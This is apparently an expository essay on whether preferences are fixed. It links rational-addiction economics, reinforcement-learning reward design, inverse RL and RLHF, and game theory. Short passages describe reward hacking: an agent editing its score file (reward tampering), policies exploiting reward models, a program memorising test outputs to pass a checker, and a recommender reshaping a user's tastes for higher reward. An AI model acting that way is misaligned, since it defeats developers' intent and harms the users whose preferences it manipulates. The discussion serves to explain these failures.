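If the café closes for part of a week and she gets only 4 cups, she buys 6 the next week, then 6.5, then 6.625, approaching 6.67, even though her income and all prices stay the same. An observer who thinks utility depends only on $c$ and $y$ will say that her taste for coffee is getting stronger, while one who includes $g$ will say that her utility function has not changed.

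In this calculation Ana takes $g$ as given each week and ignores that today's coffee will raise it. Robert Pollak and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker published models of such myopic consumers around 1970. Grossman, Chaloupka and Anderson (1998), in *A Survey of Economic Models of Addictive Behavior*, distinguish them from consumers whose short-run and long-run preferences conflict, such as Thaler and Shefrin's person who is both a far-sighted planner and a "myopic doer". For a myopic consumer, "coffee changes her tastes" and "coffee changes a state in her fixed utility function" describe the same equations, so no purchase could distinguish the two descriptions.

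A foresighted Ana behaves differently. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose she plans for only two weeks, cares equally about both and cannot save. She drank 4 cups last week, so $g = 2$. Each cup she drinks now will raise next week's $g$ by half a cup, which will cost her $p/2$ dollars if $p$ is next week's price. Her utility next week, once she has spent her money as well as she can, is $\log(10 - pc/2)$ plus terms that do not depend on $c$. She buys coffee until the gain from a little more equals the cost:

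$$\frac{1/2}{c-2} = \frac{1/2}{10-c} + \frac{p/2}{10-pc/2}.$$

The left side is the enjoyment from more coffee now. The right side is the other goods she gives up this week plus the loss next week from a stronger habit. She buys 5 cups now if she expects coffee to still cost 1 dollar next week, but only 4 if she expects the price to double. The myopic Ana buys 6 in either case.

### Rational addiction

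Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, developed this idea into a general model. Utility at each moment is $u(y, c, S)$, where $c$ is consumption of the addictive good, $y$ is consumption of everything else, and $S$ is a stock built up by past consumption. In the simplest version the stock changes at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = c - \delta S,$$

so consumption adds to it and a fraction $\delta$ wears off per unit of time. A harmful addiction is one in which a larger stock lowers the person's utility or earnings. A rational smoker therefore faces a "full price", which is the price of the cigarette plus the money value of the harm it will do her later.

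A good is addictive for someone, in Becker and Murphy's sense, if consuming more of it now makes her consume more later. They call the underlying property adjacent complementarity. A larger stock may make the next cigarette more enjoyable, but it also makes further additions to the stock more harmful, and enjoyment has to outweigh harm. If $\sigma$ is the rate at which she discounts the future, the condition in their main case is

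$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,a_{cS} > -a_{SS}.$$

The coefficient $a_{cS}$ measures how much a larger stock raises the value of another unit of consumption, and $-a_{SS}$ measures how quickly the harm from extra stock increases as the stock grows. Impatient people are therefore more prone to addiction, as are people who consume goods whose effects wear off quickly. A completely myopic person meets the condition for addiction whenever $a_{cS}$ is positive.

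When this effect is strong, small differences in past consumption can have large consequences. The toy rule $c_{\text{next}} = 1.2c - 1$ has a tipping point at 5. Someone who starts at 6 moves to 6.2, then 6.44, and keeps going up. Someone who starts at 4 moves to 3.8, then 3.56, and eventually quits. Becker and Murphy used tipping points to explain how a temporary shock can cause a lasting addiction. A soldier under extreme stress in Vietnam might take heroin, build up a large stock of past consumption, and still be above the tipping point when he comes home, even though his utility function is the same before, during and after the war. Becker and Murphy noted, however, that most veterans did end their addictions.

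They wrote that the main way to tell a rational addict from a myopic one is to see how people respond when they expect a price rise. The rational addict cuts down before the rise, as the foresighted Ana did, because the habit will become more expensive to maintain.

### Cigarettes, milk and eggs

Becker and Murphy thought that smokers looked ahead, and cited an estimate that cigarette consumption per head had fallen by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. The fall is good evidence that many people cared about their future health, but weaker evidence that utility depends on a stock of past consumption, since people with no habit would also avoid a product once they learned that it was dangerous.

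Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) tested the model more directly in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* and found that lower past and future prices both raised current smoking. The long-run response to a price change was almost twice the short-run response, so a higher federal cigarette tax would raise considerably less extra revenue in the long run than at first. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* used interviews with American adults and also rejected myopia overall, although younger and less educated smokers behaved more myopically.

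Habit alone can make a consumer's long-run response to a price change larger than her short-run response, so the gap between them is not evidence of foresight. At a coffee price of $p$, the myopic Ana buys $5/p + 0.25\,c_{\text{last week}}$ cups a week. If the price rises permanently from 1 dollar to 1.25, her consumption falls from 6.67 cups to 5.67 in the first week and eventually to 5.33. Her long-run response is a third larger than her immediate one, and a stronger habit would widen the gap. Only the response to future prices distinguishes myopic consumers from forward-looking ones.

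Researchers usually looked for that response with an equation like

$$c_t = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 c_{t-1} + \alpha_2 p_t + \alpha_3 c_{t+1}.$$

A positive $\alpha_1$ indicates a habit. A positive $\alpha_3$ on next year's consumption counts as evidence of foresight, because someone who expects to smoke more next year has more reason to keep up the habit now.

Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied the standard test to milk, eggs and oranges, and all three appeared to be rationally addictive. In the Canadian data, milk looked more addictive than cigarettes. They argued that ordinary persistence in consumption can look like foresight under this test. Suppose that each year's milk consumption equals 0.9 times the previous year's plus random noise. The best linear estimate of one year's consumption from the years before and after then gives each a weight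 of $0.9/(1+0.9^2)$, or about 0.5. Next year's consumption appears to matter as much as last year's, even though consumers in this example do not look ahead.

Economists try to avoid false positives for rational addiction by using past and future prices to predict consumption in the neighbouring years. In Auld and Grootendorst's simulations, false positives were still likely if consumption was highly persistent, or if demand caused even a small part of the variation in prices. They concluded that data collected over time often aren't enough to distinguish rational addiction from persistence.

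In *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, Dragone and Raggi (2020) defended the theory and argued that the equation was at fault. Infinitely many consumption paths satisfy it, and consumption explodes on all but one of them. They replaced it with an equation for the one stable path, which uses next year's price in place of next year's consumption. The new equation gave these results on the same Canadian data, with standard errors in brackets.

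| | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of next year's price |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 (0.100) | −0.140 (0.015) |
| Milk | 0.772 (0.160) | 0.285 (0.169) |
| Eggs | 0.832 (0.088) | 0.021 (0.050) |
| Oranges | 0.751 (0.134) | 0.136 (0.120) |

All four goods show persistence, but only cigarettes show a clear response to next year's price, and in the direction that Becker and Murphy predicted. This restores some of the evidence for rational addiction. However, the evidence comes from one country's annual totals, which for cigarettes begin only in 1968, and it uses next year's actual price instead of the price smokers expected. The estimate for milk is also too imprecise to show that milk drinkers ignore future prices. Dragone and Raggi's simulations support their equation best where the simulated consumers had no foresight, and the estimates correctly showed none. They generated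 the foresighted consumers from the equation they were testing, so its success there was expected.

### Adding history to the state in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses state augmentation to satisfy the Markov property, which requires that the next state and reward in an MDP depend on the past only through the current state and action. Sutton and Barto therefore want the state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If the state in Ana's problem contains only this week's prices and income, the same purchase brings different rewards in different weeks, and the reward function seems to drift. Adding last week's coffee to the state removes this apparent drift.

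The habit example becomes an ordinary MDP. The action is how much coffee to buy, the reward is $u$, and this week's coffee becomes part of next week's state. Suppose the problem has no final week. With a discount factor of zero, the agent cares only about the current reward, and its best policy is the myopic rule $c = 5 + 0.25\,c_{\text{last week}}$. With a higher discount factor, it buys less coffee in any given state because it takes into account that the habit lowers future rewards. In either case, one fixed policy and one fixed reward function produce purchases that change from week to week.

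If a designer put the agent's entire history into the state, the Markov property would hold automatically. But no complete history occurs twice, so the agent could not learn from its experience unless the designer also specified which histories count as similar.

### How much can a hidden stock explain?

A related problem is that an economist who puts a person's whole history into the state can fit any record of choices with a fixed utility function. Let $u(x,h)$ be 1 if $x$ is what she actually chose after history $h$, and 0 for every other option. This function never changes and fits even records that fail the revealed-preference tests, but it predicts nothing. The bare claim that some fixed function lies behind a person's choices therefore has no content, which makes Zizzo's complaint about ad hoc additions more precise. Stigler and Becker partly conceded this when they called their own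 hypothesis "trivial", in the sense that it was only an instruction to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible.

Stigler and Becker replied that explanations based on prices have to obey rules, such as the rule that demand falls when the price rises, while explanations based on changing tastes do not. They also suggested estimating the elasticity of demand for something as elusive as euphoria by measuring how much purchases of its inputs fall when the prices of all those inputs, now and in future, rise by a known percentage. Becker and Murphy have a better reply, because they commit to a single stock and a definite rule for how it grows and decays. If smokers ignored expected price rises, that would count against their theory.

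But fixed tastes alone would not produce these predictions, which depend on the particular stock and rule. Stigler and Becker expected crackdowns on heroin dealers to have little effect on how much addicts use. Becker and Murphy expected severe punishments to greatly reduce the demand for heroin in the long run, even if the most addicted respond only modestly. Both theories hold tastes fixed but differ in how past use enters the model, so data on heroin could refute one of them without refuting the assumption of fixed tastes.

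The cigarette tests have a similar limit. They test for foresight, so they can't distinguish fixed preferences from changing tastes that a smoker anticipates. A smoker who believes that each cigarette changes her tastes, and who wants to satisfy the tastes she will have next year, will also cut down when she expects a price rise. Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, describe Becker and Murphy's addict as someone like this, who considers "how current behavior will affect future preferences". Which of her tastes an economist should use to judge her welfare is a separate question that can't be answered from her response to cigarette prices.

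Becker and Murphy argued that "more than language is involved" in the choice between their theory and those based on changing preferences. Those rival theories describe two personalities fighting for control, one of which joins Alcoholics Anonymous to restrain the other. The difference is real, but price data may not reveal it. According to Dragone and Raggi, Gruber and Kőszegi added a self-control problem to the rational addiction model in 2001 and found that forward-looking addicts still responded to announced tax increases. No sharp test could distinguish their version from the original.

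State augmentation also takes as given the rule by which experience builds up and the stock a person starts with. In the simplest version of Becker and Murphy's model, everyone who has never smoked has a stock of zero, so the stock cannot explain why some of them start and others don't. Becker and Murphy therefore let events other than smoking add to the stock directly, and they discussed stresses such as divorce and unemployment. A researcher can find out whether someone has been divorced, but cannot directly measure how much "smoking capital" the divorce created. Stigler and Becker said they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. Since they assumed that everyone's tastes are much the same, their answer would have to come from differences in prices, incomes or past experience.

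## What is fixed and what is learned in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, the designer normally fixes the reward function and the discount factor. The agent learns how much reward each action tends to bring in the long run and changes its policy accordingly. Some designers estimate the reward function from people's choices instead of writing it themselves, but they nearly always assume that a single, unchanging reward function explains those choices.

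### Reward now or reward later

In an MDP, let $p(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and let $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount factor. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the discounted sum of the rewards to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1}+\gamma R_{t+2}+\gamma^2 R_{t+3}+\dots = R_{t+1}+\gamma G_{t+1}.$$

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting in that state and following the policy. As the right-hand side shows, it has two parts: the next reward, and the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next. For the best policy this gives the Bellman equation,

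$$v_*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v_*(s')\Big].$$

A small example, similar to an exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, has two states, A and B. In state A, the agent can stay and receive a reward of 1, or invest, which gives a reward of 0 and moves it to state B. In state B, it receives a reward of 3 and returns to A. The discount factor is 0.9.

An agent that always stays earns $1+0.9+0.81+\dots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$. For an agent that always invests, A is worth 0.9 times the value of B, and B is worth 3 plus 0.9 times the value of A. Solving these equations gives $2.7/0.19 \approx 14.2$ for A and about 15.8 for B. Staying once and investing from then on is worth $1+0.9\times 14.2 \approx 13.8$, which is less than 14.2, so the best policy is to invest every time.

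With any other discount factor, staying is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and investing is worth $3\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. Investing is better only if $3\gamma > 1+\gamma$, which means $\gamma$ must be above 0.5. At 0.4, staying is worth 1.67 and investing is worth 1.43. Changing the discount factor can therefore change the better choice even when the rewards stay the same, so the reward function alone does not determine what the agent should do. The reward function and the discount factor together play the same role as given preferences in economics.

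Some changes to the rewards don't affect which policy is best. Doubling every reward doubles every value, and adding 5 to every reward adds 50 to every value when the discount factor is 0.9. In a task that can end, though, adding a constant may change the best policy. An agent that loses 1 for every step it spends in a maze will hurry to the exit. If the designer adds 2 to each of those rewards, the agent gains 1 for every step and does better by staying in the maze.

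### What Q-learning revises

To solve the Bellman equation directly, the agent would need to know the transition probabilities and the reward function in advance. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes reinforcement learning as a way of solving the same equation from sampled experience. One of the best-known methods is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run value of each action in each state. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it makes the change

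$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big].$$

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a new one, which is based on the reward just received and the agent's current estimate of what will follow. The step size $\alpha$ determines how much of the gap the agent closes.

Suppose all the estimates start at zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The agent's first four moves might go like this:

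| Move | Reward | New estimate for that action |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 0.5 |
| Invest in A | 0 | 0 |
| Return from B | 3 | 1.725 |
| Invest in A | 0 | 0.776 |

After three moves, staying still in A looks better to the agent than investing (0.5 against 0). After the fourth, investing looks better, because the agent has learned that B is valuable. Its preferred action has changed, but the rewards are still 1, 0 and 3. The update changes only the entry in $Q$ for the action the agent has just taken. The agent receives the reward as a number it cannot edit.

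With enough experience, the estimates approach 15.8 for B, 14.2 for investing and 13.8 for staying. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* explains that this happens whatever policy the agent follows while learning, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink suitably. The agent therefore has to keep taking actions that look inferior. If it occasionally stays in A to explore, an observer might wrongly conclude that it has mixed feelings about investing.

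### Why the reward lies outside the agent

Sutton and Barto place the reward computation outside the agent. Their boundary marks the limit of what the agent controls, not of what it knows. The agent may know exactly how its rewards depend on its actions and still face a hard problem, just as a person may know how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

If the agent in the example could set the reward for staying to a million, it would do so and then stay in A forever, whatever the designer intended. A real program might be able to do this, for instance by writing to the file that holds its score. Researchers call such interference reward tampering. An ordinary MDP assumes it can't happen, so engineers have to make sure the assumption is true of the system they build.

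The boundary between agent and environment is relative to one agent. Sutton and Barto describe robots in which one agent's high-level decisions form part of the state that a lower-level agent faces. One program could also set another's rewards, as in models where an outer search selects them. The reward function is then exogenous for the second program but endogenous in a model that includes both programs.

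### Can a reward function express any goal?

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. If the hypothesis is right, a fixed reward function does not restrict the goals an agent can pursue.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) identified the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference relation over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories. The relation must be complete and transitive, and must meet three further conditions.

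- Independence: if Ana prefers coffee to tea, she also prefers a coin flip between coffee and water to a coin flip between tea and water.
- Continuity: if she ranks coffee above tea and tea above water, then some lottery between coffee and water is exactly as good to her as tea.
- Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a number $\gamma(t)$ from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

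Von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown that a preference relation meets the conditions other than the last exactly when some utility function $u$ ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Such a function might assign a number only to each history as a whole. The last condition is what allows us to divide that number into rewards for single steps. Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal satisfies all five conditions if and only if there are a reward function $r$ and a discount function $\gamma$ such that

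$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t\cdot h$ is the history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$. The preference relation determines the rewards, apart from the unit of measurement, and it determines the discount as well. This supports treating both as part of an agent's given preferences.

Ana's coffee habit breaks the last condition, because three days of coffee reverse her ranking of tea and coffee. Multiplying the strength of a preference by numbers between 0 and 1 can weaken or eliminate it, but can't reverse it. No reward that depends only on the current drink can represent her tastes, so the earlier treatment of habit had to add her past consumption to the state.

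A limit on an average can break independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to maximise revenue while keeping expected emissions at or below 10. Plan 1 earns 5 and emits 10, while plan 2 earns 8 and emits 12. Plan 2 exceeds the limit, so the company prefers plan 1. Now suppose that each plan has only a 50% chance of going ahead, and otherwise the taxis stay in the garage, earning and emitting nothing. On average, plan 1 then earns 2.5 and emits 5, while plan 2 earns 4 and emits 6. Both are within the limit, so the company prefers plan 2. Mixing the same garage option into both plans has reversed the ranking. Many real organisations have goals of this kind.

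Bowling and colleagues also discuss an agent that dislikes variance. It first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to receive a further 0 or a further 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it chooses the number it did not get the first time, so that the total is always 1. A reward for the current step alone cannot produce this behaviour unless the state includes the first payment.

Psychologists have found that people often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is different from behaving consistently in pursuit of it. This reply works well for a designer who is deciding what a robot should do, but it is much less helpful to a researcher who wants to infer a reward function from someone's behaviour.

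### Goals that no reward function can capture

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) began from behaviour instead of preferences over histories. In one version of their set-up, a designer lists the policies she would accept. They proved that for some lists, no Markov reward function, meaning one whose rewards don't depend on earlier steps, makes exactly the listed policies optimal.

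Suppose a robot keeps passing two crossings in turn, and Alice will accept it only if it turns left at both or right at both. If both policies are optimal under a Markov reward, then left and right are both optimal at each crossing, so turning left at one and right at the other is also optimal, although Alice has ruled it out. Abel and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that should always move in the same direction across a grid. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that, for the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because if that mixture is optimal, so is always playing rock.

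Another of their examples seems much weaker. Alice accepts one policy and rejects another, though the two differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can separate them, because they produce exactly the same events. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences from the start, and most people would probably agree that Alice has no grounds for complaint. They attribute the other kind of failure, seen in the crossings example, to a violation of temporal $\gamma$-indifference, since a turn's value depends on the turn before it. A richer state fixes this. If the robot's state includes its last turn, Alice can give a reward of 1 whenever the next turn matches it.

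Abel and colleagues tested how common the problem is by drawing 200 random lists of acceptable policies at a time in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some lists had no reward function, and the share that had one fell as the policies on a list became less alike. Random lists are probably not much like the tasks people care about, so an engineer can't use these shares to estimate how often her tasks will lack a reward function. She can check her own task with the paper's efficient algorithm, which either constructs a suitable reward function or reports that there is none.

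Abel and colleagues found tasks that a designer can express with a separate reward function for each of several environments, but not with one reward function that works in all of them. For these tasks, the designer needs to know where the agent will operate before choosing its rewards. Economists usually expect a person's preferences to stay the same when prices or laws change, so a reward function tailored to one environment may not represent a stable preference in their sense.

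### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Some rewards are hard to specify by hand, such as how many points a household robot should lose for scuffing a wall. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, a researcher instead infers the reward function from the behaviour of a person who already does the task well. Economists have a closely related method called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields independently arrived at very similar mathematics.

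In both fields the researcher assumes that the person maximises expected discounted reward in an MDP. She proposes a reward function, works out how someone with those rewards would behave, compares this with the observed choices and revises the function. Real people don't always take the action that looks best, so the model must allow for some randomness. Economists usually attribute this randomness to factors that only the person can see. Machine-learning researchers often add a bonus for varied behaviour to the objective. Under standard assumptions, both approaches lead to a formula in which better actions are more likely but worse ones still occur.

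According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application uses Google Maps. Its developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, to capture how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

Economists more often want to predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences under that tax and simulated the car market under different taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The simulation uses the preferences estimated under the old tax to predict choices under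 the new one. If cheaper new cars made people fonder of driving, the simulation would miss that effect, the omission Bowles warned about.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even unlimited data on behaviour may not reveal the reward function. Suppose we watch someone in the two-state example who always invests, and we know that her discount factor is 0.9, that investing pays 0 and that B pays 3. Her behaviour is optimal whenever staying pays less than about 1.42, so we can't tell whether staying pays 1, 0 or −50.

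If an agent's choices are partly random, their frequencies show how much better one action is than another, which rules out some reward functions. But some quite different reward functions still fit the choices equally well.

| | Stay in A | Invest in A | Return from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Second reward function | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of always investing is $(0+0.9\times3)/0.19$ under the first function and $(1.8+0.9\times1)/0.19$ under the second, both about 14.2. The first function describes someone who gives up reward now to get more later, while the second describes someone who enjoys investing more than any other available option.

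The second function comes from the first by potential shaping, which adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, for some function $\Phi$ of the state. Here $\Phi$ is 0 in A and 2 in B, so the agent gets an extra 1.8 on the way into B and gives back 2 on the way out. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showed that it also leaves the choice frequencies unchanged in the two most common models of partly random behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result for one of those models from finite lists of states and actions to much more general ones.

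This ambiguity does no harm if the only aim is to reproduce the behaviour in the same environment, since investing is optimal under both reward functions. It matters if the environment changes. If the route to B closes, so that investing just leaves the agent in A, someone with the first set of rewards will stay and collect 1 each time, while someone with the second will keep investing and collect 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result. When rewards depend on the next state as well as the action, data from one environment may place essentially no constraint on the rewards that matter in another.

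Suppose we also watch a second person, who has the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.3. Under the first reward function, staying is worth 1.43 and always investing 0.99, so she should usually stay. Under the second, always investing is worth 2.31, so she should usually invest. Her behavior would therefore show us which function is right. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition under which watching two people with the same rewards but different discount factors, environments or both reveals those rewards up to a constant.

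The method works only if both people have the same reward function, which is close to Stigler and Becker's assumption that tastes are similar across people. To recover rewards from behaviour, a researcher has to hold something constant across the people or situations she compares. If rewards can also differ between them, she can't tell whether a difference in behaviour comes from rewards or from something else.

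### Learning rewards from comparisons

Designers can also show people two pieces of behaviour and ask which is better. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that a person prefers option 1 to option 2 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

If two options have equal rewards, a person picks each half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better option, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that predicts these rewards. Its designers adjust it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

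The formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so rewards of 5 and 4 fit the same answers as rewards of 1 and 0. The size of the gap is inferred entirely from how often people disagree with the majority choice. If everyone always picked the better option, we could learn only the order of the options from their answers. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 would then fit as well as 100, 2 and 1, although a coin flip between the best and worst outcomes is worth the same as the second-best outcome under the first set and much more under the second. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that noisy comparisons can contain more information than perfect ones, but only if the noise has the form that the model assumes.

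Fitting a single reward to many people's choices can hide disagreement among them. Suppose 73 out of 100 people choose a short explanation over a long one. The fitted reward for the short explanation is about 1 higher, whether all 100 people slightly prefer it and sometimes choose the long one by mistake, or 73 firmly prefer the short one and 27 firmly prefer the long one. In both cases, a policy that maximises this reward gives everyone the short explanation.

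Learned rewards remove one part of the original assumption, since the designer no longer has to know the reward function beforehand. But the function she is trying to estimate is still exogenous. In the framework of Skalse and colleagues, the data come from a true reward function $R^*$, which does not change as answers arrive. A good algorithm updates its estimate with those answers until it converges to a function that would have produced the same data.

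### How language models get their rewards

Developers of large language models use both learned rewards and rewards that they write. They first train a model to predict text, then adjust it in post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, the developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to give answers that score highly. Rawat's survey also covers methods that replace some human judgements with judgements from another AI system. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons, but its derivation still starts from the Bradley–Terry formula and a fixed reward function.

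Developers can often train models on mathematics and programming without human judgements. An automatic checker compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs its code on a set of tests. In its January 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said it had trained an early version, R1-Zero, with simple rules that rewarded correct answers and the required format. It avoided neural reward models because it found that the policy could learn to exploit them during large-scale training. It later used reward models for more open-ended requests, where no rule could identify the right answer.

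Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem, and the checker gives 1 to the two correct ones and 0 to the rest. The average is 0.25, so training makes the two attempts that scored above it more likely and the other six less likely. After many such problems, the model's solutions may have changed a lot, but the checker still applies the same rule.

A checker is the clearest case of an exogenous reward, since nobody's tastes affect the reward once the developers have chosen the problems and tests. But it can still reward a program that doesn't do what the developers want. If a checker tests a sorting program on only three lists, a program that has stored the three correct outputs gets full marks without being able to sort any other list. Sutton and Barto's warning about rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces applies here too.

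### When the rewards themselves change

A reward function can change independently of the agent or because of what the agent does. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever determines the current rewards, such as a listener's taste in music. If her taste drifts by itself, its next value $\theta'$ depends only on the present one, and we can write $p(\theta'\mid\theta)$. If what a music service plays, $a$, also affects her taste, we have to write $p(\theta'\mid\theta,a)$.

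When rewards drift, the main problem is keeping the agent's estimate up to date. Suppose an agent estimates a reward by averaging everything it has received. After 1,000 rewards of 1, the reward rises to 3. A hundred steps later, the average has reached only 1.18. An agent that instead moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new reward will by then be almost exactly at 3, but its estimate will never fully settle if the rewards are noisy. If the designer can observe $\theta$, she can also include it in the state, as she could with the seasons in Ana's café.

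Rewards are harder to infer from behaviour when part of the state changes by itself. Rolland and colleagues prove that in this case, observing more people, however many, can't identify the reward function, even up to a constant. For example, if we add 5 to all of a person's rewards on sunny days, her best policy stays the same, because she can't make the sun shine. We therefore can't infer from her choices how much she enjoys the sunshine itself.

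If the agent's actions affect $\theta$, the ordinary MDP calculation gives the agent a reason to change it. The two-state example can illustrate this with the same numbers. In state A, a listener has her present taste, and a music service can play songs worth 1 to her. Investing means playing music she doesn't enjoy, which is worth 0 but gives her a taste for it. In state B she has that taste, and one session of the music is worth 3 to her before the taste fades. With a discount factor of 0.9, the service should keep changing her taste, because that returns 14.2, while always playing to her present taste returns 10.

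The Bellman equation treats changing a listener's taste the same way as moving a robot to a better place. It adds up the rewards from each session, measured by her taste at the time, and doesn't account for whether she wanted her taste to change. Dynamic reward MDPs (DR-MDPs) represent her changing reward functions separately, so a designer has to decide which of them should count.

Records of what people listened to may not show which kind of change happened. If a service plays more jazz to everybody for a year and ratings of jazz rise from 1 to 3, the recommendations may have caused the rise, or jazz may have been coming into fashion anyway. The service could find out by playing the extra jazz to a random half of its listeners. If ratings rise to 3 in that half and to 1.5 in the other, about 0.5 of the rise is drift and 1.5 is the effect of the recommendations, as long as the two groups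 don't influence each other.

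## How do games and multi-agent systems take preferences as given?

Game theory and multi-agent learning take preferences as given because they include each player's payoffs in the definition of the game. Players choose strategies, learn about one another and sometimes punish one another, but nothing they do changes how much each outcome is worth to them. McCain's *Endogenous Preference and Coalition Formation* points out that these preferences determine which outcomes are stable and also, as in consumer theory, serve as the standard for judging those outcomes.

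### A game and its payoffs

A normal-form game lists the players, their available actions, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ana and Ben each choose to cooperate or defect. Ana's payoff comes first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ana gets more by defecting whether Ben cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), and the same is true for Ben. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own. Both players get 1, although they would each have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

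An equilibrium doesn't tell us how the players reach it. Learning models do, and they leave the payoffs alone too. Suppose the members of a large population play this game in random pairs, a share $x$ of them cooperate, and people gradually switch to whichever action has been earning more. A standard equation for this process, the replicator dynamic, is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)\big[u_C(x)-u_D(x)\big],$$

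where $u_C$ and $u_D$ are the average payoffs from cooperating and defecting. Here cooperators earn $3x$ and defectors earn $5x+(1-x)$, so the bracket is $-(1+x)$. It is negative for every $x$, and cooperation dies out even if 99% of people start by cooperating. The share of cooperators changes throughout, while the numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0 stay where the modeller put them.

### How much guilt does cooperation need?

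Nothing in this set-up requires players to be selfish. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a utility function for people who dislike unequal outcomes. For two players with monetary payoffs $x_i$ and $x_j$, it is

$$U_i = x_i - a\max(x_j-x_i,0) - b\max(x_i-x_j,0).$$

The parameter $a$ measures how much player $i$ minds being behind, and $b$ how much she minds being ahead. Later writers often call these parameters envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that $b$ is no larger than $a$ and lies between 0 and 1. At $b=0.5$, someone who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At $b=1$, she would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce her lead, which Fehr and Schmidt found implausible. They put no upper limit on $a$. At $a=4$, someone who is behind would give up a dollar to make the other player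 lose 1.25 dollars.

If the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are dollars, a player's utilities become:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3$ | $-5a$ |
| Defect | $5-5b$ | $1$ |

Cooperation is now a best reply to cooperation if $3 \ge 5-5b$, or $b \ge 0.4$, because cooperating costs her 2 dollars and closes a gap of 5. But cooperating with a defector brings $-5a$, which is never better than the 1 she gets by defecting. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium however guilty the players would feel about exploiting someone.

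With $a=b=0.6$, the bracket in the replicator equation becomes $5x-4$. Everyone eventually cooperates if 90% of people do at the start, but cooperation dies out if only 70% do. With $b=0.3$ and the same $a$, the bracket is $3.5x-4$, and cooperation disappears from any starting point short of everyone cooperating. The prediction therefore depends on the value of $b$, which the modeller supplies.

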